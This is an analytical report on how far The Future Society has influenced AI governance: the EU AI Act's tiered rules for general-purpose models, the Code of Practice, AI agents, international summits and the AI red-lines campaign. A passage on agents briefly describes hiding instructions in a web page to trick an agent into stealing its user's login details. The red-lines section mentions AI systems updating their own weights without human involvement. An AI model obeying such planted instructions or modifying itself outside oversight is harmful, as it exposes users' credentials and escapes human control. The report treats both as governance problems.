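# The Future Society's influence and track record in AI governance

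## What is The Future Society, and how does it compare with similar groups?

The Future Society (TFS) is a nonprofit that tries to influence how governments regulate artificial intelligence (AI). It works in the United States and Europe, and its mission, according to The Future Society's *Press Room*, is to "align AI through better governance". AI researchers use "align" to mean making a system's behaviour fit what people want from it, but TFS applies the word to laws and institutions. The group cannot make rules itself, but its staff publish research, send recommendations to lawmakers and regulators, sit on expert committees and bring officials together, most visibly at the Athens Roundtable, a yearly conference on AI and the rule of law. In Idealist's *The Future Society*, a profile on a nonprofit jobs website, the group describes its field as ranging from laws and regulations to voluntary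 standards and corporate policies.

### Origins and change of focus

Nicolas Miailhe, a former regional director for South Asia at the French defence and aerospace company Safran Sagem, co-founded TFS in 2014 at the Harvard Kennedy School, the university's school of government. His Tufts Global Leadership biography gives the original name as "The Future Society at Harvard Kennedy School" and dates its AI Initiative, a programme on the rise of AI, to 2015. TFS's own account on Idealist also begins in 2014. The separate American charity came a little later. Its earliest tax return in ProPublica's *Future Society Inc*, which uses US tax authority records, is for 2016, when the charity took in $20,100 and spent nothing. It is registered in Boston, according to Charity Navigator's *Future Society Inc*.

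TFS had a wide remit in its early years. *Nicolas Miailhe*, a speaker biography from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), lists the group's three lines of work as the global governance of AI, responsible AI for development, and AI and the rule of law. *The Future Society*, an older profile on the website of the accounting and consulting firm EY, gives the group's mission as the "responsible adoption" of AI and other emerging technologies, and lists services including consulting, seminars and educational programmes.

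The Future Society now emphasizes what could go wrong with the most capable AI systems. Its *Research and Insights* page presents work on security, sovereignty and geopolitics. A piece of 6 November 2026 sets out five steps by which governments could deliver on the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, starting with agreement on rules that can be verified. Thirty countries and the EU have endorsed the Call. ("Frontier" models are the most advanced of their time.) The rule of law, an older interest, is still the theme of the Athens Roundtable, but the word "adoption" no longer appears in the mission statement.

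TFS's sources of income also changed, and did so earlier. In 2019, according to tax data on ProPublica, fees for services brought in $313,199, two-thirds of all income, and the charity ended the year owing slightly more than it owned. In 2020 contributions supplied 94% of income. By 2024 fees had fallen to $40,000, about 1% of income. This matters when judging TFS's influence because a consultancy's clients choose the questions it works on, while a group funded by donations can choose its own, within the limits of what donors will pay for.

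Nicolas (Nick) Moës, an economist, took over the leadership only after that. The 2023 filing lists Miailhe as president, paid $150,000, and Moës as director of EU AI governance. The 2024 filing lists Moës as executive director, paid $163,600, and Miailhe, still president, at $19,000. That is roughly an eighth of Miailhe's pay the year before, which suggests a handover early in 2024. So Moës probably inherited the gift-funded model.

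Both leaders have held seats inside the bodies TFS hopes to influence. Miailhe belonged to the OECD expert group that developed the organisation's AI Principles, and represented civil society on the steering committee of the Global Partnership on AI, an initiative of governments. According to Foresight Institute's *Nick Moës*, Moës was active in drafting the EU's AI law and building its enforcement mechanisms, and until 2024 represented Belgium on international and European committees for AI standards. Such seats give real access, but they also make TFS's influence harder to assess, since it is hard to tell whether TFS, Belgium or Moës himself deserves credit for a point he won in a standards committee.

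### The European rules in question

TFS's largest claims concern the EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. The Act bans a few uses of AI, attaches conditions to others and leaves most alone, depending on the harm they could do. In *How Brussels reproduces Silicon Valley technosolutionism*, Flores Moleón (2026) calls it the world's first comprehensive regulation of AI.

A general-purpose AI model, such as the one behind a chatbot, can do many different tasks, and companies can build it into many products. The Act's rules are organised by how AI is used, which makes them hard to apply to these models because their makers cannot know every use in advance. The Act therefore gives providers of general-purpose models separate duties, with extra duties for the most capable models, which carry "systemic risk", the Act's term for risk of large-scale harm.

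The AI Office, a body within the European Commission (the EU's executive), enforces those duties. The Act's rules for general-purpose AI models would have little effect if the office lacked the staff or expertise to check on companies. A group that cares about the rules therefore has reason to lobby over the office's design as well as the law's wording.

The 2025 Code of Practice is a voluntary guide to how providers of general-purpose AI models can meet their duties under the Act. Flores Moleón sees a tension between public oversight and the growing role of technology companies as joint stewards of the rules when a binding law is paired with a voluntary code. A group's success in getting a sentence into the Act also counts for more than getting the same sentence into the Code, because every provider must obey the Act.

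### Three comparable groups

Of the many organisations that lobby on AI, three are similar enough to TFS for a useful comparison, though none does quite the same work.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), also founded in 2014, is the campaigner among them. It lobbies governments, runs public campaigns, produces a podcast and funds other organisations. According to its website, its policy staff work in the United States, in Brussels and at the United Nations in New York and Geneva, where they press for a treaty on autonomous weapons and a new international agency for AI. FLI's *Annual Report 2024* puts the year's spending at $17.4 million, including $8.4 million on grants and $5.3 million on policy research, outreach and advocacy. Income that year was only about $85,000. FLI is funded largely by a 2021 gift from Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, so it can campaign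 for years without raising money.

GovAI began at Yale University in 2016 and is now a think tank in London that produces research and trains people. According to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), it spent $11.9 million in 2025, nearly double the year before, and grew from about 30 full-time staff to 40. Some 18,000 people applied for its three-month fellowships, and either 74 or 81 took part (the report gives both figures). About 60% of former fellows have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after finishing, and recent ones have gone to the UK's AI Security Institute, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. GovAI researchers also advise AI companies on their safety policies, whereas TFS's descriptions of itself hardly mention companies as an audience. One GovAI researcher, Markus Anderljung, was a vice-chair in the drafting of the Code of Practice.

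The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), in Brussels, specialises in foresight. It develops scenarios for new technologies before they reach the legislative agenda, then advocates policies based on them. AI is one of its four subjects, alongside biotechnology, neurotechnology and climate interventions. CFG's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) puts spending at €7.28 million (roughly $8 million) and income at €5.58 million, with reserves covering the gap. If the four programmes were of equal size, the AI programme and its share of overheads would cost about as much as all of TFS.

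The table lists spending first because income is a poor measure of these groups' size. TFS's income grew by a factor of about 4.5, from $755,388 in 2021 to $3,406,697 in 2024, while its spending grew by a factor of about 2.7. It spent $1,927,009 in 2024 and saved the rest of that year's income. Judged by income alone, FLI would look very small.

| Group | Latest annual spending and income | Staff | Location | Main method | Main audience |
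|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Future Society | $1.9 million spent, $3.4 million income (2024), from ProPublica | At least 6: the paid officers and senior staff on the 2024 filing | United States and Europe | Policy research and advice, convening | Governments, EU institutions, international bodies |
| Future of Life Institute | $17.4 million spent, about $85,000 income (2024) | 22 named staff | United States, Brussels, UN in New York and Geneva | Advocacy, public campaigns, grants | Lawmakers, diplomats, the general public |
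| GovAI | $11.9 million spent (2025) | 40 full-time, including visiting posts | London, with a Washington office planned for 2026 | Research, training | Governments and AI companies |
| Centre for Future Generations | €7.3 million spent, €5.6 million income (2025) | 35 full-time equivalents | Brussels | Foresight, advocacy | EU policymakers |

GovAI spent roughly $6 million in 2024, about three times as much as TFS. Its spending appears six times as large because the figures being compared come from different years. Grants also inflate FLI's total, but its policy budget alone was well over twice TFS's entire spending.

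FLI can fund allies, recruit famous signatories and put an issue in front of voters, so one would expect its influence to be broad and visible, and to show in whether governments act at all. Its defeats can also be public, as in 2024, when its main American effort was supporting SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill. The legislature passed the bill, but the governor vetoed it. It is hard to tell how much credit FLI deserves for its successes, partly because it funds some of the organisations it works with.

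GovAI's influence is probably slower and more diffuse. A fellow who joins a regulator may shape a rule five years later without mentioning GovAI, and a concept from one of its papers may pass through several other papers before it reaches a law. Appointments such as Anderljung's are an exception, because one can identify the person, the document and the year. CFG probably matters most before an idea has been put into legal text, and least in late negotiations over a clause.

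TFS is too small to work in any of these ways on a large scale. With under $2 million a year, it cannot shift public opinion on two continents or train a generation of officials. It can pick a few technical questions, learn them better than the officials who have to settle them, and take part in the discussions. Any influence TFS has had is likely to be on a definition, a threshold or the design of an enforcement body, and usually shared with partners who wanted the same thing. TFS is unlikely to be the reason the EU decided to regulate general-purpose AI models.

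### Four tests of influence

Groups like these have a strong incentive to describe their work favorably because donors read the descriptions. FLI's leaders call the AI Act a milestone that they helped shape, and TFS is one of several other groups that can also claim some credit for it. Meetings, reports and press interviews show that a group was active, but showing that it had influence takes more evidence, most of which comes from answering four questions.

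If a group made its proposal after the decision, it may have helped to spread or defend the idea but cannot have supplied it. CFG says its plans for a "CERN for AI", a joint European research centre modelled on the physics laboratory near Geneva, helped move the idea to the top of the EU agenda. But Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, had already floated the idea in 2024, before CFG wrote either of its reports on it. CFG was therefore not the source, though it may well have developed the idea and kept it under discussion. Negotiators often settle a clause weeks or months before the formal vote, so a paper published in between comes too late to influence the wording.

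A text match is a similarity between what a group proposed and what a law or declaration later said. A shared unusual number or peculiar definition is good evidence that one document drew on the other, while a shared stock phrase is almost no evidence. For example, a hypothetical group called Clear Rules might publish a paper in March urging that AI companies report serious incidents "without undue delay". In June, a parliament passes an AI law with exactly that requirement, and Clear Rules announces a victory. But the phrase comes from the country's old product-safety law. The parliament's lawyers copy it into every new bill, and Clear Rules had copied it too. The paper didn't change the law, even though it came first and used the same words.

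Outside attribution is a statement by someone outside the group, such as an official or a negotiator, that the group affected an outcome. It is strongest when the person was present, has nothing to gain and names the clause that the group affected. Much of what groups publish doesn't meet that standard. CFG's annual report quotes Kai Zenner, an adviser to the member of the European Parliament Axel Voss, saying that no one else uses foresight for digital policymaking and that "we desperately need it". Zenner is well placed to judge and may be sincere, but he is praising a method and doesn't connect CFG to any decision. Groups also choose which endorsements to print, and they leave out officials who found their advice useless.

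Counterfactual influence is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the group. This test matters most to a donor and is the hardest to apply, because nobody can observe how a negotiation would have gone without one lobbyist. The evidence is always indirect: what earlier drafts contained, how many other groups made the same demand, which way the governments were already leaning, and how close the final vote was. A group can pass the other three tests and fail this one if its proposal came early, the law used its words and an official thanked it, but ten larger organisations were asking for the same thing and the Commission had wanted it from the start. An organisation of TFS's size has a better chance of influencing neglected clauses, where a few competent pages may be the only advice an official receives.

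## Did it shape the EU's rules for general-purpose AI?

*General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) ranks the rules for general-purpose AI models among the most controversial subjects of the AI Act negotiations in autumn 2023. The negotiations ended on 8 December after a 36-hour session. TFS had published its own plan ten weeks earlier. The Act resembles that plan in several respects, but other groups had published similar ideas by then, and the Commission floated a similar idea within a week of TFS's plan. TFS therefore plausibly contributed to the rules but is unlikely to have originated them.

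### The blueprint of September 2023

The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. The popularity of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, surprised EU legislators. In June 2023 the European Parliament responded with a list of duties for makers of "foundation models", roughly what the Act now calls general-purpose AI models. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing's article *AI Act at risk* (2023), Parliament wanted those duties to apply regardless of a model's level of risk.

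TFS wanted graded duties instead. Its blueprint, *Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown* (27 September 2023), has three tiers. The lightest covers generative AI systems, which produce content such as text and images. TFS counted more than 400 providers of these systems. The middle tier covers "Type-I" general-purpose models, with about 14 providers, and the top tier covers "Type-II" models, the most advanced, with about 10. Six companies appear in both model tiers, so the two tiers together cover about 18 companies. Type-II providers would have to meet every requirement on TFS's list, Type-I providers some of them, and providers of generative AI systems fewer still.

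TFS separated models from the systems built on them to keep the rules proportionate. For example, a ten-person company that builds a tutoring app on a model rented from a large developer cannot retrain the model or inspect its training data. Requiring it to do either would burden the company without making anyone safer.

TFS distinguished Type-I from Type-II by the generality of a model's capabilities, or how many different things it can do, which TFS thought was a good predictor of risk. Generality is hard to measure, so TFS proposed using training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into making the model, as a stand-in. Developers know this figure and can predict it before training starts because computing is one of their main costs. TFS regarded compute as a provisional measure that regulators should keep updating until someone found a better one.

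### How much of it is in the Act

| Point | TFS's blueprint | The Act as adopted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels of duty for models | Two: Type-I and Type-II | Two: all general-purpose AI models, and those with systemic risk | Match |
| How the duties stack | Type-I providers have a subset of the Type-II duties | Article 55 adds duties to those in Articles 53 and 54 | Match |
| Generative AI systems | A third, lighter tier | No such tier in the rules for general-purpose models | Dropped |
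| What puts a model in the upper level | Generality of capabilities | "High-impact capabilities" | Partial match |
| Practical measure | Training compute | Training compute above 10²⁵ operations creates a presumption | Match in kind |
| Keeping up to date | Update the measure, replace it when possible | The Commission amends the threshold and adds benchmarks | Match |

Under *Article 51*, regulators presume that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, all providers of general-purpose models must write technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Providers of models with systemic risk must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce risks, and report serious incidents.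 Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, they must test their models too, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave.

The Act uses generality to decide whether a model counts as general-purpose, but whether it reaches the upper level depends on how it compares with the most advanced models. A very broad but mediocre model could therefore have ranked higher under TFS's generality criterion than under the Act. In practice the difference may be small, since both approaches use compute as a fallback.

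The Act most closely resembles TFS's work in its reasoning. Recital 111, one of the explanatory passages before the articles, requires thresholds to be "strong predictors of generality, its capabilities and associated systemic risk" (text published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). TFS had likewise argued from compute to generality and from generality to risk. This similarity is better evidence of influence than the presence of two levels alone, although anyone justifying a compute threshold would probably have made a similar argument.

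The vocabulary is weaker evidence of influence. In September, TFS was using the term "general-purpose AI models", while Parliament used "foundation models" and the Council, which represents the member states, used "general-purpose AI systems". The official texts adopted TFS's term in November, but it is also the obvious way to merge Parliament's wording with the Council's, and FLI had used it in July.

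### Who else had the idea

Others had argued before TFS for singling out the most capable models. In July 2023, Anderljung (a researcher at GovAI), Barnhart and colleagues proposed safety standards for these models in *Frontier AI Regulation*. While Parliament's approach was still a proposal, the Brussels think tank Bruegel objected in *Adapting the European Union AI Act to deal with generative artificial intelligence* that imposing every duty on every provider would entrench the leading companies.

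The Commission then made an oral proposal for two levels of rules at a negotiating session on 2 and 3 October. All foundation models would follow good practices such as documentation and testing, and those with significant impact would have further duties, perhaps including outside audits. A source told the French news service Contexte that "size could be a criterion". Open Future's *Commission proposes a “two tier compromise solution” for foundation models* (2023) relays this report and notes that the proposal strongly resembled a paper that Open Future, itself a policy group, had published in July.

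TFS published its blueprint five days before that session began. The Commission could hardly have read the blueprint, agreed on a position and presented it in that time, but TFS had worked on the subject for two years and may have shared its thinking with officials before publication.

TFS is more likely to have influenced the choice of compute as the measure. In early October the Commission's sources were still vague about where the line would fall. Euractiv reported that Spain, which then held the Council's rotating presidency, shared a paper of possible compromises on 17 October. The paper included a tier of "very capable" foundation models that regulators would identify by training compute. The measure TFS had recommended therefore appeared in an official negotiating paper 20 days after TFS published its recommendation. Spain's version also had three tiers, but they differed from TFS's.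 Its third tier was for systems with very large numbers of users, and it had no separate tier for generative AI.

Industry disliked the measure. In a joint statement, *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), the European AI Forum, the German developer Aleph Alpha and two other companies denied that a given amount of compute correlates with a model's capabilities, and predicted that companies would easily get around the threshold. Google argued more carefully that October in *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI*. It conceded that larger models tend to be more capable when the design, training method and data stay the same, but said that developers constantly change all three. It added that two models could use identical compute and differ greatly in safety because only one developer had checked its data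 and tested the result. Google preferred to judge models by their performance, much as crash tests judge cars, and to leave the details to voluntary codes.

The lawmakers kept compute in the rules despite Google's objections. Those objections are a good argument against treating compute as a measure of risk. They are a weaker argument against using it as TFS proposed, to decide which models to examine more closely, because a compute figure is available before the model is finished, when its performance can't yet be tested.

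The final Act also includes much of what Google had asked for. It provides for benchmarks alongside compute, lets companies show compliance through a code of practice, and omits the separate tier for widely used systems, which Google wanted removed. If similarity to the final text proved influence, Google could claim about as much as TFS.

For some weeks it was unclear whether these models would face any binding rules. The tiered approach seemed close to agreement on 24 October, but France, Germany and Italy then called for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". The Commission circulated a compromise on 19 November, according to a law firm's blog post, Technology's Legal Edge's *EU AI Act Update* (2023). On 28 November Spain sent the member states a full draft, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023).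 It had the two levels now in the Act, and a model would reach the upper one if its training compute exceeded 10²⁶ operations or it had at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

In its summary of the blueprint, TFS recommends a compute threshold but doesn't give a number. The number in the November draft has an obvious precedent in President Biden's executive order on AI, which set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations on 30 October. The final Act's threshold is ten times lower, so it covers more models. Anyone who could show that they secured that change would have a stronger claim to influence than TFS has on the general idea of a compute threshold.

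The Future of Life Institute credits "years of dedicated policy work" for its part in the Act, but it had opposed the Act's two levels of duty. In July, Brakel and Uuk (2023) warned in *FLI Position Paper* that if general-purpose AI were split into classes with different burdens, developers would stop small European companies from building on their models in order to stay in the lighter class. They also wanted outside auditors to certify these systems before release and developers to run "know-your-customer" checks on the businesses using them, but the Act requires neither.

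FLI did better on the definition. Brakel and Uuk stressed that a general-purpose system performs a range of "distinct" tasks. Spain's November draft had "distinctive tasks", and the Act has "distinct tasks". However, Parliament's definition already contained nearly the same phrase, so FLI's influence may have been limited to changing "distinctive" to "distinct". FLI also urged lawmakers to put the duties in the Act itself rather than leave them to later Commission rules. Lawmakers did so, but Parliament had taken that position a month before FLI's paper.

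### The AI Office

TFS cannot have supplied the idea of an AI Office. Parliament's June 2023 text already provided for one, and FLI endorsed it in July, more than two months before TFS published its blueprint. FLI's Brakel and Uuk wanted an independent agency that would meet regularly with developers and civil society, report annually on foundation models and give approved researchers access to advanced systems.

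TFS's blueprint did include measures for effective enforcement, and the body's powers were still undecided at that point. Akin Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023) reports that on 7 November Spain proposed giving the Commission sole responsibility for investigating and enforcing certain duties of foundation-model providers, with the power to demand access to a model to do so. Three weeks later the Council of the European Union had a draft that placed the AI Office inside the Commission, to make the best use of resources, and gave it the support of a scientific panel that could raise alerts about particular models. The EU adopted this arrangement, which is more centralised than the national supervision that applies to most AI systems but less independent than the agency FLI had in mind.

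The Future Society's *TFS supports the approval of the EU AI Act*, a statement of 30 January 2024, praises the office and the panel of independent experts and urges governments and Parliament to approve the law. The negotiators had settled the design more than seven weeks earlier, so the statement shows what TFS liked but not what it had helped to obtain. Parliament needed little persuading and passed the Act in March by 523 votes to 46.

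Better evidence would have to come from inside the process. The case that TFS influenced the compute measure would be considerably stronger if the EU's Transparency Register, where lobbyists register, showed meetings between TFS and the officials behind the October paper. A negotiator's account of where the measure came from would be even stronger evidence.

### The Code of Practice

Torchio and Goodger explain in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (2025) that the Act leaves providers a lot of room to interpret their duties, and that the Code is meant to clarify those duties while other bodies develop technical standards. This makes the Code a natural place for a group with TFS's expertise to seek influence, because a small change to a testing requirement can alter what a company does before it releases a model.

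Thirteen chairs and vice-chairs, including Oliver, Peukert and GovAI's Anderljung, presented the third draft of the Code in March 2025. TFS's director, Moës, was not one of them, so he had to persuade the people responsible for the text as an outsider.

The third draft of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice contained two commitments for all providers of general-purpose models and 16 more for providers of models with systemic risk (European Commission, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, 2025). It opened the last round of drafting, and contributors had from 11 to 30 March to comment. The Future Society (TFS) responded with *Closing the Gap*, which makes five recommendations for improving the draft. By then, two earlier drafts had fixed much of the Code's structure. TFS had joined the debate by November 2024, when its newsletter featured an opinion piece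 on the Code, so any influence it had may well date from those earlier rounds.

The Future Society was one of many groups that contributed to the Code of Practice. The European consumer organisation BEUC had been contributing since September 2024, and thanked the chairs in its *Feedback to third draft of the AI Act’s Code of Practice* (2025) for holding a workshop with civil society groups. But taking part did not guarantee results. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) belonged to three of the working groups, yet complained that the third draft moved "further away from the spirit of the EU AI Act" and severely limited what companies had to disclose to the public.

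The final Code appeared in July 2025. For each systemic risk, a company that signs it must work out scenarios of how the harm could happen, then analyse the risk using model evaluations, estimates and monitoring after release. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that the company must then decide whether the risk is acceptable before going ahead. To credit TFS with any part of this, someone would have to find a recommendation that the final Code satisfied and the third draft did not, then rule out the influence of other contributors who wanted the same change. Until someone does this for the five recommendations in *Closing the Gap*, their effect on the Code remains unproven.

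### AI agents and enforcement

TFS has since turned to AI agents, systems that pursue a goal over many steps with little human supervision, for instance by writing and running software or making purchases. This subject suits a small group better than the 2023 negotiations did, because legislators wrote the Act before highly capable agents existed and officials now have to work out how it applies to them.

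*Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act* (Staes-Polet, 2025) presented TFS's first report on how the Act applies to AI agents in April 2025. The report describes an agent as a general-purpose model plus "scaffolding", the software that lets it use tools and act. The Act can therefore apply twice. The company that makes the model has one set of duties, and those who build or use the agent have another, which depends on how risky its use is. TFS matched possible safeguards to the relevant articles of the Act and to the companies that would have to adopt them.

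The European Commission now gives a similar answer in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act*. It says that an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and also count as an AI system, and that the law does not treat agents as a separate category. This agreement suggests that TFS read the Act correctly, but it is poor evidence of influence because the Commission's lawyers could have reached the same view from the Act alone.

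By 2026 TFS's researchers were more critical. Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026), in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, argue that the Act covers agents in principle but falls short in practice on performance, misuse, privacy, equity and oversight. The Act's accuracy requirement, for example, assumes an output is either right or wrong, but an agent that allocates housing assistance has to balance speed, fairness and fraud prevention, and may have no single correct answer. The Act's privacy rules suit a fixed set of data that a company can check before launch, but an agent keeps collecting data as it works. The Act also requires a way for people to stop a high-risk system, but stopping an agent does not undo a payment it has already made.

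The Act leaves a gap in responsibility for misuse. Attackers can hide instructions in a web page to trick an agent into stealing its user's login details. Gardhouse and Oueslati point out that providers of the underlying models must address misuse risks, while providers of agents have only general cybersecurity duties, and that the attacks listed in the Act are older and simpler than this.

Their requests are specific enough for outsiders to check later whether they were met. They want the AI Office to explain how far a model provider must anticipate the use of its model in agents, what counts as adequate protection against loss of control, and who is responsible when interactions between several agents cause harm. The Code acknowledges the danger from such interactions but offers no guidance on it. If few others have asked these questions and the AI Office answers them in TFS's terms, TFS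 will have a better claim to influence than it has on the tiers.

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and under the Act as adopted, the Commission could begin fining providers a year later. Gardhouse and Oueslati consider the duties for models with systemic risk still vague, which gives the AI Office's guidance considerable weight. The law is also still changing. The official text in the European Commission's *Article 51* incorporates amendments up to 27 July 2026, including those from a package called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The technical standards for high-risk systems have been delayed to late 2026. When TFS's researchers asked in May for those standards to cover agents, the committee writing them had not yet finished.

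## Has it shaped AI summits and policy outside the EU?

TFS's influence on summit declarations is harder to trace than its influence on the AI Act, because governments write declarations in private and in general, non-binding terms, while the Act has numbered articles and a trail of drafts. TFS has gained access to the summits fairly easily, but its most distinctive proposals have mostly been absent from summit outcomes, although a statement by 21 countries in September 2026 came close to what TFS had sought in its largest campaign. Its most direct contribution to a government's policy outside the EU was probably in Rwanda.

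### The Paris consultation

France hosted the AI Action Summit on 10 and 11 February 2025. In September 2024, TFS and four other organisations opened a consultation on what the summit should do. The others were the online consultation platform Make.org, the French Digital Council, the AI & Society Institute and a technology policy centre at the Paris university Sciences Po. The Digital Council advises the French government, and Make.org's *AI and Democracy* promised that the summit's organisers would receive a summary in December. This gave the consultation semi-official standing but did not commit the organisers to anything.

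Citizens took part through an online vote. The results page, *What are your ideas for shaping AI to serve the public good?* (2024), lists 11,661 participants, 649 proposals and 121,325 votes. Participants were self-selected and could take part only in English or French, so the results are a poor guide to world opinion. TFS ran the expert part. Its interim report drew on 84 experts, and the total later passed 200, from universities, nonprofits, unions and scientific organisations on five continents, according to The Future Society's *Citizens and Experts Unite*.

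The table compares the main recommendations with the summit's declaration, which the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published in full.

| Recommendation | What the summit produced | Result |
|---|---|---|
| International scientific cooperation on AI risks | Renewed support for a UN scientific panel on AI | Match, but governments had already agreed to the panel |
| A report card on companies' commitments, and clear thresholds for oversight | A mention of companies' earlier voluntary commitments | Absent |
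| An international task force on disruption to jobs | A network of observatories on AI and jobs | Partial match |
| A "GreenAI Leaderboard" and mandatory efficiency standards | An observatory on AI's energy use | Partial match, without the mandatory standards |
| AI for health care, climate action and fighting disinformation | A platform and incubator for public-interest AI | Match in theme |

The summit adopted ideas for funding and studying AI and left out those that would have put pressure on companies. The ideas it adopted were also in the most general areas. The French hosts had already made public-interest AI and the future of work themes of the summit. Governments had agreed to the scientific panel in the UN's Global Digital Compact, which they adopted four days after the consultation opened. TFS had a small part in the preparations for that agreement. It was one of at least 17 organisations,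 including the OECD, GovAI and DeepMind, in a joint submission that the Future of Life Institute coordinated.

The summit's declaration has three principles: science, solutions and policy standards. In November, *FLI Interim Recommendations for the AI Action Summit* (Bello, 2024) had grouped FLI's advice under nearly the same three headings. FLI was probably following the hosts' plan for the summit. If so, the match isn't evidence that the hosts followed FLI's advice.

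TFS's expertise was most relevant to thresholds for oversight, in which leaders showed little interest. *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that many civil society organisations were extremely disappointed by the declaration and by the summit's focus on advancing the AI race. The United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign even this declaration, so a stronger one would have been unlikely to succeed however well TFS had argued for it.

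### The Athens Roundtable

The Roundtable has tended to meet where officials were writing rules. *Niki Iliadis*, The Future Society's profile of its head of international work, lists the 2022 edition at the European Parliament in Brussels, during the negotiations over the AI Act. The 2023 edition took place in Washington, a month after President Biden's executive order on AI.

The seventh edition brought 140 people to London on 4 December 2025, with the OECD and UNESCO as partners. Speakers included the UN's technology envoy, India's high commissioner to the UK, an adviser from the EU's AI Office and a policy executive from Anthropic, according to The Future Society's *Facing the Stakes of AI Together* (2026). It was also an official pre-summit event for India's AI Impact Summit of February 2026, according to an announcement on the OECD's AI website, *Facing the stakes of AI together* (2025).

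Two closed sessions that afternoon dealt with unacceptable risks and with serious AI incidents, in which AI causes or nearly causes harm. Any influence the Roundtable had on India's summit should be visible on those subjects, but the summit went in another direction. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) describes a shift away from "AI safety" as the organising idea and towards adoption and development. The United States endorsed the resulting voluntary Delhi Declaration while continuing to oppose formal global governance of AI. Casovan, in *Notes from the AI Governance Center*, also noticed more emphasis on cooperation and shared tools. This is the closest parallel to the Roundtable's interest in common systems for reporting incidents, but it is much too general to trace to one meeting in London.

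Official status is weak evidence of influence, because a host government can give it to many events without promising to read their conclusions. Carnegie India's *Global Technology Summit Innovation Dialogue 2025* had the same status a week later. India's foreign ministry helped to organise it, and it drew over 200 people to its closed sessions and more than 1,200 to its public ones.

Evidence from attendance has a similar weakness. An official may come to explain a settled policy or to meet colleagues, and people who accept an invitation to discuss AI risks are likely to care about them already. Outside attribution is also hard to get because TFS held the closed sessions under the Chatham House Rule, which means participants can use what they hear but can't reveal who said it.

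Working with international organisations does not necessarily mean influencing them either. The session described in The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention and Preparedness* (2026) built on the OECD's existing work on monitoring incidents, so in this case TFS was drawing on its partner's ideas. With UNESCO, TFS created an online course on AI and the rule of law, whose pilot drew more than 4,400 registrations from over 140 countries. The course may have been useful to many of those who registered, but it did not give TFS a say in UNESCO's policies.

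### The call for red lines

An AI "red line" is a ban on a use or behaviour of AI that is too dangerous to permit under any circumstances, such as letting an AI system decide to launch nuclear weapons. On 22 September 2025, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa announced a call for such bans at a UN meeting, according to a press release from the Global Call for AI Red Lines (2025). On its website, the campaign urges governments to reach an international agreement, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026.

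TFS runs the campaign with the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), and each supplied one of the two lead organisers. TFS therefore deserves much of the credit for the campaign's existence and reach. More than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations signed at first, and the totals have since passed 300 and 90. Signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's two lead negotiators on the AI Act. Many of the political signatories are former presidents and ministers, who can attract attention but no longer negotiate for their countries.

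*Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) reports that Hinton, Bengio and other scientists had already recommended a set of red lines after a meeting in Beijing. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, leading AI companies promised to set thresholds beyond which they would consider a risk intolerable. TFS and CeSIA added a deadline and a plan for meeting it. Under this plan, states could endorse the first red lines at India's summit and develop a fuller list at a UN meeting in Geneva in July 2026. By December, either the UN General Assembly would invite negotiations or a group of willing states would issue a joint statement launching talks on a binding treaty.

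The campaign's account of its progress includes a workshop in Delhi but no endorsement of red lines by the states at the summit. The workshop was part of an invitation-only side event organised by AI Safety Connect and another group. According to Communications of the ACM, two TFS co-founders, Miailhe and Cyrus Hodes, started AI Safety Connect, so the workshop was more a meeting among allies than a breakthrough with governments.

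TFS had already tested the idea at the London Roundtable, where 76 experts from 16 countries discussed which red lines were needed and how to enforce them. TFS's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) lists seven areas, including weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of human control. Roundtable participants discussed banning AI systems from updating their own weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) without human involvement. They also saw that this line would be hard to draw, because AI already helps to build better AI and any limit on self-improvement could look arbitrary, and that a universal limit would need the United States and China to cooperate.

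There was strong consensus on requiring independent tests before companies release a model. But participants broadly agreed that gradual steps through existing laws and coalitions were more practical than waiting for an ambitious treaty, and they expected governments to avoid binding international limits. Less than three months after TFS had helped launch a call for an enforceable agreement by the end of 2026, its own experts thought governments were unlikely to accept one soon.

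The campaign also reports that the same six areas of risk "surfaced independently" at each of its six workshops, which it takes as a sign of possible agreement. This is weak evidence because the workshops all discussed the same call, so participants may have repeated its examples.

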